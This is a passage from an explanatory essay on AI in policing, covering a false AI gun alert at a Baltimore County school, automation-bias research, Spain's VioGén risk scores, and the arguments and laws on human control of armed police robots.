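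Some of the disputed claims matter a great deal in deciding who was at fault. Engel says the principal "overrides the cancellation", which implies that she knew about it, but the inspector general says she overlooked it. Her letter to parents the next day mentioned the cancellation before her call to the school's officer, but this does not settle the question, because on either account she had learned of the cancellation by then.

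It is also uncertain what the responding officers knew. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, said all the officers had photographs of Allen holding the bag (Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*). The lawsuit claims they failed to look at the picture before drawing their guns. County police said soon after the incident that officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That defence is weaker if the officers had the photograph, though a small picture that had already misled two people might have misled them too.

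Kamdang said people in this case "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That seems right about anyone who accepted the alert without checking it. But the safety officials used their own judgement and were correct, and the principal studied the image before she acted. She needed to know that three people had already dismissed the alert, which she could not have learned from the image.

### How a warning loses its uncertainty

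The principal wrote to the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Six minutes after she contacted him, the first police officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", wording that left out her doubt.

Some uncertainty had been lost earlier, in the alert's confidence rating, which the students' complaint gives as 90 per cent. A detector's score generally reflects how closely an object resembles the guns the detector was trained on. It can be read as the chance that the object is a gun only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes in similar places. Guns are so rare in schools, and fewer than 1 per cent of the county's alerts needed police, so a 90 per cent score there cannot be taken to mean that nine in ten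 such alerts show a gun.

An alert also turns a graded estimate into a yes or no. Once the score passes the threshold, people discuss "the gun alert" in the same way whether the software was barely over the threshold or nearly certain. A screenshot of the alert won't show that it was later cancelled. The automated cancellation went to the original recipients, but the picture on the school officer's phone did not change.

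Repeating an alert can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose an alert has a 1 per cent chance of showing a real gun, so the odds are 1 to 99. Two independent witnesses then report a gun, and each is ten times as likely to report one when there is a gun as when there isn't. The odds rise a hundredfold, to about even. But if the two people are only repeating the alert, the chance is still 1 per cent. An officer who hears about the gun from a dispatcher, who heard it from a colleague, who heard it from a principal, may think several people have seen the gun.

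A dispatcher can put a machine's warning in context in a few seconds without reading out statistics, for example by saying, "Camera software flagged a possible gun; nobody at the scene has seen one." The officer then knows where the warning came from, how far anyone has checked it and what to look for first.

### Dispatch messages and the decision to shoot

Nobody fired a shot at Kenwood, so the case cannot show how a false warning affects an officer's decision to shoot. Paul Taylor, an American criminologist and former police officer, tested this in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020). He put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator, in which a dispatcher sent them to a possible trespass. The dispatcher told some officers that the man there appeared to have a gun, told others that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and told the rest nothing about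 what he was holding. Taylor assigned the messages at random.

When the officers confronted the man on the screen, he quickly pulled out an object. The table shows how many officers shot him when the object was a phone.

| What the dispatcher told officers | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
| He appeared to have a gun | 62% |

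In Taylor's scenario, a false report of a gun more than doubled the error rate. In the button-pressing experiment by Johnson and colleagues, a similar warning raised mistaken shootings only from 13.3 to 21.7 per cent. The two tasks differ in many ways, but a dispatcher's words probably have more influence when a man makes an ambiguous movement that looks like drawing a weapon than when the image is a clear photograph. The 28 per cent figure also shows how hard Taylor's scenario was, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how often officers make this mistake on patrol.

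If dispatchers are usually right, it is reasonable for an officer to rely on them, because ignoring them will make her slower to protect herself and others when there is a gun. This reliance also helped the officers who heard about the phone, who made errors at less than a quarter of the rate of officers who heard nothing. Accurate reassurance can apparently protect a harmless person, which is a strong reason to make sure that cancellations reach officers on their way.

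A machine's alert would almost certainly have the same effect as Taylor's false report if the dispatcher mentions a weapon but not the software, because the officer hears the same kind of message and cannot tell that a camera produced it. The school system's description of the Kenwood call does not mention software.

The effect of a warning is harder to predict when officers know it came from a machine. A photograph with a box around the "gun" may be more persuasive than a stranger's phone call, or officers may be able to see that the object is a bag of crisps. Frequent false alarms may also make officers sceptical. One officer at Kenwood reportedly told the students that "AI is not the best", though only after the search. No published experiment seems to have repeated Taylor's test with an AI alert, so the claim that such an alert would make officers more ready to shoot is an inference from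 his results.

This would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could show officers the same ambiguous scene after a report of a gun from a caller, from camera software, or from camera software whose alerts are mostly false. A fourth group would hear that staff had cancelled the alert. The test would need both armed and unarmed men, because if every man were unarmed, a message that stopped officers from shooting anyone would look like a success.

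### Deferring to random advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, even what one can see. It can make people overlook things or see things that are not there. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. When the computer failed to point one out, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Many students also followed a mistaken prompt that the other instruments contradicted. In a school, a guard might overlook a gun after he stops watching the monitors because the gun detector is silent.

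Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied life-or-death decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. After they answered, a robot or a virtual agent gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

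The agent's opinion was random, but participants reversed their answer in most of the cases where it disagreed with them. According to the university's summary, their initial answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final answers about 50 per cent. Random advice contains no information about the target, so following it can only pull accuracy towards chance. Participants also felt more confident when the agent agreed with them, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right.

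The experiment's design encouraged deference. The symbols had disappeared, so participants relied on a fading memory and could not check the agent's claim. They were volunteers, not trained officers, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect could be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that Dutch participants deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people do not always give machines special authority, at least when they have time to think.

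### Accepting only the advice that fits

Police officers in the Netherlands did not defer blindly to a machine's advice either. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The recommendations either matched or contradicted what officers would be expected to think from their professional experience, and only some came with an explanation.

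The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations made no detectable difference to their trust. Selten and colleagues note that following only matching recommendations helps when the software is wrong and the officers are right, because the officers can correct it. The same tendency makes fair software less likely to correct biased officers, since they will reject advice that conflicts with their bias.

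The Dutch officers and Holbrook's volunteers may have behaved differently because the officers had more evidence of their own. An officer considering a familiar kind of case has reasons for her opinion that she can weigh against the software's advice, while someone trying to remember an image that flashed past has almost nothing to weigh against a confident voice. If so, an officer may ignore software about a neighbourhood she knows well but defer to it about a dark shape in a stranger's hand. The experiments also differed in country, task and time pressure, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

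An officer who accepts the machine's advice only when it matches her own view makes the same decisions she would have made alone, but with more confidence, while one who always defers makes the machine's decisions. Neither habit makes good use of having two judges. Suppose an officer is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Suppose too that when the two disagree, she can take a second look, which gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

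| How the officer uses the advice | Accuracy if the machine is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the machine is random |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it only when it matches her view | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows it | 90% | 50% |
| Looks again whenever they disagree | 97% | 88% |

With the better machine, the officer and the machine are both right in 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and disagree in 26 per cent. If she settles 95 per cent of those disagreements correctly, she is right in about 97 per cent of all cases. Even the random machine helps, because she checks some of her own mistakes when it disagrees with her. These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the second look giving her better evidence. She may gain very little from looking longer at the same blurred picture.

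### How often Spanish police change the score

VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for domestic violence cases, provides a larger record of what police do with a machine's advice. An officer completes a questionnaire with a woman who has reported abuse, and the software grades the risk of another attack. The grade helps determine what protection she receives. The officer can raise the grade if it seems too low.

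The research organisation Eticas reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers left the system's risk grade unchanged about 95 per cent of the time. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the rate may have changed.

A 95 per cent acceptance rate is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it. An officer may agree with the score because it is reasonable, or because her own answers to the questionnaire produced it. Officers also could not lower the score, so some who left it unchanged may have disagreed with it. To detect automation bias, researchers would have to ask officers for their own grade before showing them the machine's, as Durham did with its custody officers, and then check which officers changed their minds and whether they were right to do so.

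Accepting a low score can still be fatal. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings. VioGén had graded 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These figures don't give the death rate for each grade, because they leave out the women who survived. If most women get low grades, many of the killings will be in that group even if the grades are informative. But the 55 deaths show why officers should be able to challenge a low score and have time to do so.

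### A clarinet and an imaginary football match

A reviewer who sees the same picture as the software may make the same mistake. In December 2025, ZeroEyes' system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. According to Ars Technica's *School security AI flagged clarinet as a gun* (2025), he was wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day and holding the instrument like a rifle. The alert passed ZeroEyes' human review, the school locked down and police came.

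The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, denied that this was an error, arguing that it was better to send police than not to. His argument defends the threshold for passing on an alert. If a reviewer's job is to pass on anything that might be a rifle, a clarinet held like one arguably qualifies. But the remote reviewer could add little beyond a second opinion on the object's shape. Someone at the school who knew about the dress-up day could have glanced at the boy and supplied the missing context.

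West Midlands Police made a different kind of mistake with a general-purpose AI assistant when assessing the risk of violence at Aston Villa's match against Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, England, on 6 November 2025. The force's intelligence referred to disorder at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. After police advised local officials that the Villa match was high-risk, the officials barred Maccabi's fans from attending.

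The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026, he wrote to correct this, saying that the nonexistent football match had come from Microsoft Copilot. Checking a list of West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the mistake in a minute or two.

The invented match was only one of the inaccuracies in the force's case, so Copilot did not cause the ban by itself. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which had looked for evidence to support its preferred conclusion. Police apparently failed to check a claim that fitted their existing view, much as the Dutch officers trusted recommendations that matched theirs. The force also had weeks to prepare, but time does not help if nobody uses it to look for contrary evidence.

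### What makes a review effective

A reviewer needs evidence that the software did not have. At Oviedo, that evidence could have come from a teacher in the corridor, and in Birmingham from a fixture list. For a gun alert, it might be a view from another camera or a call to an adult at the scene. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that school officials confirm that the evidence shows a firearm before calling the police about an AI alert. This check would help most if the official could see more than the image that had already persuaded Omnilert's reviewer.

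Getting that evidence takes time, which a real attack may not allow. Kenwood's safety officials needed up to two minutes, while the Antioch student fired all his shots in 17 seconds. A school could tell police at once that it has an unconfirmed alert and keep checking it while officers drive there, so that they lose little time if the gun is real. But this works only if officers hear that the alert is unconfirmed and can slow down or turn back when someone cancels it. Reviewers also need to be attentive enough to use the time, which is hard at the end of a night shift.

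The reviewer must have the authority to cancel, and everyone else must know who has it. After the incident, a school system spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's officer, then clarified that administrators were supposed to deal with the central safety office. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because the school system provided no attendance records. The county retrained them in November 2025. The inspector general recommended training senior staff and police twice a year, which seems sensible given how far the Canadian officers' situation awareness ratings had fallen six months after their course.

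No procedure should forbid a principal from calling the police if she believes she can see a gun, because the safety office could also be wrong. Baltimore County Public Schools now expects administrators with concerns to speak directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule would have prevented the response at Kenwood, but it could delay help if someone cancelled a real alert by mistake. A person who has seen a gun in person, not just in the alert, should not have to wait for the reviewers to agree.

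Finally, the cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. Omnilert responded to the lawsuit by saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but sending a second text message does not guarantee this. Suppose each of the 15 recipients has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them misses it and still believes there is a gun is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. With five recipients, it falls to about 23 per cent.

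The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees the alert in the same format. Neither step would update a screenshot that someone has already forwarded. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

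The Lawyers' Committee therefore proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Officers would also learn that the call started with an AI alert. Under such a system, the dispatcher would have found the cancellation before sending the first car, even if the principal had missed the text message and the school's officer had forwarded the screenshot.

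## Arguments for keeping human judgement involved

At Kenwood, three safety officials corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, but other people then sent armed police anyway. We therefore can't assume that people reliably do better than machines, so a good argument for human involvement has to show what a person adds to a decision and whether that would still be worth having if the software improved. The five main arguments concern competence, error-checking, accountability, dignity and discretion, and all of them matter most for decisions to use force.

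### Remote control and machine decision

In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine others. After a standoff in a building, police sent in a robot carrying explosives and detonated them, killing him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that no police force had killed a suspect with a robot before. Officers, not the robot, judged that the man was a threat, chose to kill him and set off the bomb.

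This was remote control, in which a person decides to use force and a machine delivers it from a distance. In a machine decision, software determines whether, when or against whom to use force. No police agency appears to let software make these decisions by itself.

A robot can be automatic in one respect and remotely controlled in another. Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American police and other public safety agencies had federal waivers for drones that navigate with AI, often with a person managing the video feed. If such a drone carried a weapon that only the operator could fire, its flight would be automatic but any use of force would be remotely controlled. Conversely, an operator might steer a robot and press the trigger while software chose which of three men to aim at. The software would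 then have made the most important decision.

### Competence

The argument from competence says that machines do not understand enough about the situations in which police use force.

1. Whether force is justified depends on context, such as what a person intends and how he responds.
2. People understand context better than machines do.
3. Whoever understands the situation better should decide.
4. Therefore a person should decide whether to use force.

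Some evidence supports the second premise, since the best system that Mustafa and Husain tested on British police video missed more than a third of the events. But officers misjudge context as well. The officers in Cleveland mistook a 12-year-old boy for a man of about 20, and the high grades that Greater Manchester officers gave to domestic abuse calls were barely better than guesses. Where software ranks cases better than officers do, the third premise is an argument for the software.

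This argument would no longer hold if machines became better judges. That would be true even though an officer can ask a man what he is doing, because a robot with a loudspeaker could ask him too.

Proving that a machine was better than human officers would be difficult. Suppose officers wrongly shoot someone in one of every 1,000 confrontations with people who may be armed, and a manufacturer claims that its robot would do so less than half as often. If the robot's true rate were one in 2,000, its chance of making no mistakes in *n* confrontations would be (1 − 1/2000)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 6,000. A city would therefore need about 6,000 confrontations without a wrongful shooting before it could accept the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

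The manufacturer could safely collect some of this evidence by recording what the software would have done while officers made the decisions. But when an officer fired and the software would have waited, nobody would learn what the person would have done next if the officer had held fire. The officers and the software would disagree most often in the hard cases, where the evidence is most needed.

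### Error-checking

Another argument accepts that machines may judge well and relies only on their making different mistakes from people.

1. People and machines tend to be wrong about different cases.
2. Each can therefore catch some of the other's mistakes.
3. A mistake about force can kill someone.
4. Therefore a person should check a machine's decision before it harms anyone.

One argument for human review is that even a person who judges threats less accurately than the machine can prevent some wrongful shootings. Suppose a robot's software misjudges 1 per cent of both harmless and dangerous people, a human reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of each, and their errors are independent. The robot would fire at 1 per cent of harmless people if it relied on the software alone, but at only 0.1 per cent if the reviewer had to agree. Requiring agreement would also reduce the share of dangerous people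 it stops from 99 to 89.1 per cent, because the reviewer would wrongly block some correct decisions to fire.

The reviewer's effect on the total number of mistakes depends on the share of people who are dangerous, *q*. She prevents 0.009(1 − *q*) wrongful shots per person and adds 0.099*q* misses, so she reduces the total if fewer than one in 12 people are dangerous. If the software's error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, that threshold would fall to one in 112. The argument therefore weakens as machines improve, though it would hold for longer for someone who considers a wrongful shooting worse than a miss.

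Critics can also challenge the first premise. A reviewer who has only the same evidence as the software, or who defers to it, will repeat many of its mistakes, as happened at Oviedo. The argument does not justify the review unless the reviewer has other evidence.

The premises of this argument also support machine checks on people. For example, a pistol could lock when its camera detected a phone in a suspect's hand. That might have saved the bystander in Baldwin's staged shooting, but it might also get an officer killed if the software misidentified a gun as a phone. The argument supports having both a person and a machine judge the threat, but it doesn't establish that the person should make the final decision.

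### Accountability

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, the title of Stanciuc's (2026) report about United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, is the central claim of one argument for keeping human judgement involved.

1. When the state injures or kills someone, somebody must be able to explain the decision and face consequences if it was wrong.
2. A machine can't do this.
3. Therefore a person must be responsible for the decision.

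Sampson asks how a citizen would complain about the use of a police power if an AI system were partly responsible for it. The research centre where he works has surveyed thousands of people about whether they fear that police would pass the blame to AI.

Blame can also pass from the machine to a human operator who had little control over what the machine did. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with two seconds to stop a robot from firing would be in this position.

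The conclusion also doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. When a car's brakes fail, a court can make the manufacturer pay, even though nobody can punish the brakes. A city could similarly accept liability for everything its robots did. A victim's family might find it easier to claim damages from the city than to sue an officer, because American courts often protect officers from paying damages.

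Defenders of the argument can reply that paying compensation for a mistake is different from explaining it. A police chief who approved the software two years ago can explain why he bought it, but perhaps not why it shot a particular man. If the software follows a short written rule, the people who wrote the rule can answer for the result, but nobody can do so if even the software's makers cannot explain its outputs.

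This argument would hold even if machines became better judges, because a very accurate machine would still sometimes kill the wrong person, and that person's family would deserve an explanation. Remote control meets this need fairly easily, provided that police know who operated the robot and keep a recording of what the operator saw.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. He applied his concerns to policing in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016). Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons, in both war and policing, would reduce people to data and could not understand the value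 of a human life.

1. It violates a person's dignity to kill him through a process that cannot grasp what his life is worth, even if the killing would otherwise be justified.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. Therefore no machine should decide to kill anyone.

An officer who fires within half a second hardly has time to think about what a life is worth either. The people at risk may also care more about surviving than about who or what decides to shoot. Suppose officers would wrongly kill 20 people a year and robots would wrongly kill 10. Keeping the officers would mean 10 more wrongful deaths a year for the sake of a better process.

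Supporters can answer that the officer is at least capable of understanding. She may hesitate because the man is crying, or feel remorse afterwards. Supporters can also say that most people would prohibit torture even if it sometimes saved lives. But the comparison with torture assumes that killing by machine is wrong in itself, which is what the two sides disagree about. The argument seems most persuasive in a siege, when someone has time to consider the man's life, and least persuasive when an attacker is shooting into a classroom.

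Making machines more accurate would not answer the dignity argument, which would stop applying only if they came to understand what a life is. There is no agreed test for that understanding.

The Policing Project warns that police controlling a robot remotely may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project says in CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* that officers who decide from a distance may not appreciate the gravity of what they are doing. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same scenarios in person and through a robot's camera. Remote operators could instead prove less likely to use force, because an operator in another building has no reason to fear for her own life.

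### Discretion

After the 1981 riots in Brixton, London, Lord Scarman told Parliament that discretion was "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Sampson uses this definition to ask how much discretion police should give to AI.

1. Any workable rule on force will permit it in some cases where using it would be wrong.
2. Nobody can list all these cases in advance.
3. An officer at the scene can recognise one and hold back.
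4. Therefore a person should keep the power to hold back.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy with a knife has ignored three orders to drop it, and the rules now permit the officer to use a Taser. The officer notices that he keeps looking at his mother, who is standing behind the police line. She asks the mother to speak to him, and he puts the knife down. A program that applied the rule exactly would have used the Taser.

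Discretion is also one of the main ways bias enters policing. New York officers apparently stopped Black people on weaker evidence than White people, and the rules allowed them to. A department could limit the damage by letting officers use less force than the rules permit but never more. Even so, officers might show mercy mostly to people who resemble their own children. To detect this, the department would have to record when officers held back as well as when they used force, and few records of police encounters do so.

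If discretion is only a skill, this argument would no longer hold once machines were better at it than officers. Sampson suggests that AI could already advise officers on an action's likely effects and the alternatives. He also warns that relying on AI could weaken officers' own skills, which would make them worse at overruling it.

Human officers can also refuse orders. A government that wants police to fire on peaceful protesters has to persuade many officers, and some may refuse. With armed robots, it might need to give only one instruction. Better judgement about threats would not remove this danger, because a robot could recognise that the protesters were no threat and still fire when ordered to. Remote control preserves the safeguard only if there are enough operators for refusals to make a difference.

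### The case for a robot that can wait

The best-known case on the other side is *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), in which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of its target. It has no fear or anger, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. Arkin was writing about war, and he claimed only that robots might do better than people, not that they would be perfect.

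His argument fits policing well in some respects. Officers often justify shootings by saying they feared for their lives, as Felix did when he clung to the moving car outside Houston. Many officers are short of sleep. Taylor's experiment also showed how easily a mistaken dispatch message can lead officers to shoot. A robot could have approached Tamir Rice and waited as long as it took to find out what he was holding.

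But most of the benefit in these cases comes from keeping officers out of danger, which a remotely controlled robot also does. Its operator can wait too, and think about the boy's age while she does. Letting software decide would add speed and remove any remaining anger or tiredness.

A robot that can wait won't necessarily do so. Its owner might have good reason to program it to protect itself, since someone could take the gun from an armed robot that never resisted. In Dallas, police believed that sending officers in would be too dangerous, so they ended the standoff by using an expendable robot to kill the suspect. The robot let them avoid exposing officers to danger, but it also gave them another way to use force.

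Unarmed drones provide a weak test of whether sending machines first reduces police use of force. World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨*, drawing on reporting by CalMatters, describes a study published in February 2026 by a criminal law centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The study found that drones shortened police response times, but found no evidence so far that they reduced police shootings or use of force. Officers usually still arrive after the drone, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a robot replaced them.

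### When a man may be reaching for a gun

Suppose a man in an empty car park ignores an order to show his hands and reaches inside his jacket. An officer standing in the open may not be able to respond in time if the man draws a gun. If a robot faces him instead, and no one else is near, shooting him would protect only the robot. The robot should wait, even if he turns out to have a gun and fires at it.

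The answer changes if a bystander is next to him. Let *p* be the chance that the man is about to attack, and let *k* be the average number of innocent people he would kill if he attacked and the robot had waited. Shooting now kills a harmless man with probability 1 − *p*, and waiting leads to an average of *pk* innocent deaths. Shooting therefore saves innocent lives on average only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

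| Who is in danger | Average deaths if he attacks (*k*) | How sure the robot must be |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot | 0 | It should never shoot first |
| One bystander, whom he would kill half the time | 0.5 | More than 67% |
| A crowd, in which he would kill three people | 3 | More than 25% |

This assumes that the robot never misses, and it is not a legal test. But it shows that the advantage Arkin describes shrinks when other people are in danger, because waiting for certainty then risks their lives rather than the robot.

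A remote operator might do worse than an officer at the scene here. If she needs 380 milliseconds to react, as the officers in the reaction experiment did, and the video and her command take another 200, the robot will respond after 580. Software on the robot might respond within 50 milliseconds of seeing the gun. It could then safely wait until the gun was visible, which would protect both the bystander and a man who was only reaching for his wallet. (The figures for the delay and the software are invented.)

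A drawn gun often doesn't settle who the threat is, which weakens even the best case for letting a machine decide. A man drawing a pistol on an apparent bystander might be a plain-clothes officer who has seen that the other person has a knife. Software that fired within 50 milliseconds would have no time to ask him. Sometimes the robot could do better by driving between the two people, which uses its main advantage without anyone having to shoot.

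### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Some critics think that human oversight often does more harm than good. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when the software is wrong. He also found that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can defend a poor program by saying that a person makes the final decision.

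Parts of this objection apply closely to gun detection. Omnilert and ZeroEyes both cite their human reviewers to defend their products, but neither publishes how many mistakes those reviewers catch. If having a human reviewer can make almost any error rate sound acceptable, a school may buy a detector it would otherwise have rejected.

Green does not conclude that the software should act alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could use the system. This standard might delay some useful tools. The officials at Kenwood did catch the mistake, but a school can't tell from one success how often its staff will succeed.

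An agency could meet the second part of Green's test by mixing known true and false alerts into its reviewers' work. A reviewer helps identify real threats only if she cancels a larger share of the false alerts than of the real ones. If she cancels 60 per cent of each, she does no better than someone cancelling 60 per cent of all alerts at random.

### Four forms of human involvement

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control.

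A robot that needs approval does nothing until a person agrees to each act, while one subject only to a veto acts unless someone stops it in time. If the radio link fails, only the robot subject to a veto will fire. A veto also has to give people enough time to use it. Kenwood's officials took up to two minutes to cancel an alert, so a two-second veto over a shooting would be almost meaningless.

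Under supervision, one person watches many machines and intervenes when something seems wrong. Suppose 20 robots each face a difficult decision once an hour, and the supervisor needs three minutes to understand each one. She would have no spare time, and whenever two decisions came at once, at least one would have to wait or go unchecked. Finally, people can set rules beforehand, such as the threshold for an alert or the circumstances in which a robot may fire, and leave the machine to apply them.

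| Argument | If machines became better judges | Human involvement it requires when force is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lapses | Approval, as long as people judge better |
| Error-checking | Weakens and may lapse | Approval, or a veto with enough time and separate evidence |
| Accountability | Remains | A named person with real control; setting rules is enough only if they make the outcome predictable |
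| Dignity | Remains | Approval of each act by someone who considers the person |
| Discretion | The skill may lapse, but the power to refuse remains | At least a workable veto, held by many people |

Having a person supervise many machines addresses none of these arguments very well when the machines can use force. It is much more reasonable when the machines only flag possible threats, because the supervisor can check a sample of flags afterwards and adjust the threshold. The dignity argument also hardly applies to a flag that leads only to a second look, although it might apply if the flag meant officers would arrive with their guns drawn.

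### Oversight and crime prediction in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will mostly require that people be able to supervise and override the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include software that grades emergency calls and police software that assesses a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, so Spain's VioGen would probably qualify. The Act's high-risk list does not name camera software that detects guns.

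When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Article 5 goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. This exception makes sense for a detective with real evidence against a suspect. But the word "solely" could cause trouble if a force argued that a tool was lawful because an officer also looked at the file, which would be an example of Green's second problem.

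### Armed police robots in the United States

American rules on armed robots come mostly from cities and police departments. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remotely controlled robots with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. Within days, after protests, the supervisors reversed course and barred police from using robots to kill. The original policy kept the decision with people, so fear of machine decisions alone cannot explain the reversal.

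A draft New Orleans police manual that was online in June 2026 allowed weapons on drones with written approval from the Superintendent of Police. The rule did not cover who or what would decide to fire them. Gault (2026), in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, reports that the version published on 1 July bars weapons of any kind. The department told him that the earlier text was only a draft and that it would not arm its drones. In August the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). St. Louis police also ruled out armed drones in the policy they presented in November, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026).

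Federal rules prohibit flying a drone with a dangerous weapon, although the 2018 law behind them lets the aviation regulator authorise exceptions. The rules don't apply to ground robots. Companies' promises add little protection. Skydio wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it was not the company's place to tell the military what it could do with them.

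The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for much stricter laws in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026). It wants them to prohibit both drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers. It also says cities and states should not buy weaponised machines at all. A New York City bill that would ban armed police robots but not drones falls short of this standard.

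EFF was responding partly to Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. Its drones are meant to distract a school shooter, crash into him or spray him with irritants. EFF objects that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a moving drone may hit the people fleeing behind it. In an attack like the one at Antioch, though, nobody else may arrive in time. Whether the drones would help is an empirical question that the demonstrations do not settle.

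EFF's proposals would prohibit remote control as well as machine decisions, so the five arguments don't fully justify them. An officer who fires pepper spray through a robot can still use context and discretion, and can answer for what she did. The better reasons for a ban are that distance may make force too easy and that weapons bought for rare emergencies may come into routine use. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed restrictions on armed police robots in 2024, arguing that police sometimes need remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force (DroneXL, *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones*, 2024). A ban could lead to more deaths if officers had to go in with guns instead.

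In 2026, Massachusetts lawmakers considered a compromise, *House No. 5444*, which would make it a crime to operate a robot fitted with a weapon, whether the robot acts on commands, sensor data or both. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, police could still use robots in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where the constitution requires one and would have to report on their use of the robots. Because the bill covers robots however they are controlled, police could not avoid the law by describing a robot as remotely controlled, but the bill also has no stricter rule for decisions made by machines.

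### The United Nations talks and policing

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 produced no rules for police. After a week in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating limits on killing by machines without human control or accountability, but decisions required consensus, and Stanciuc reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

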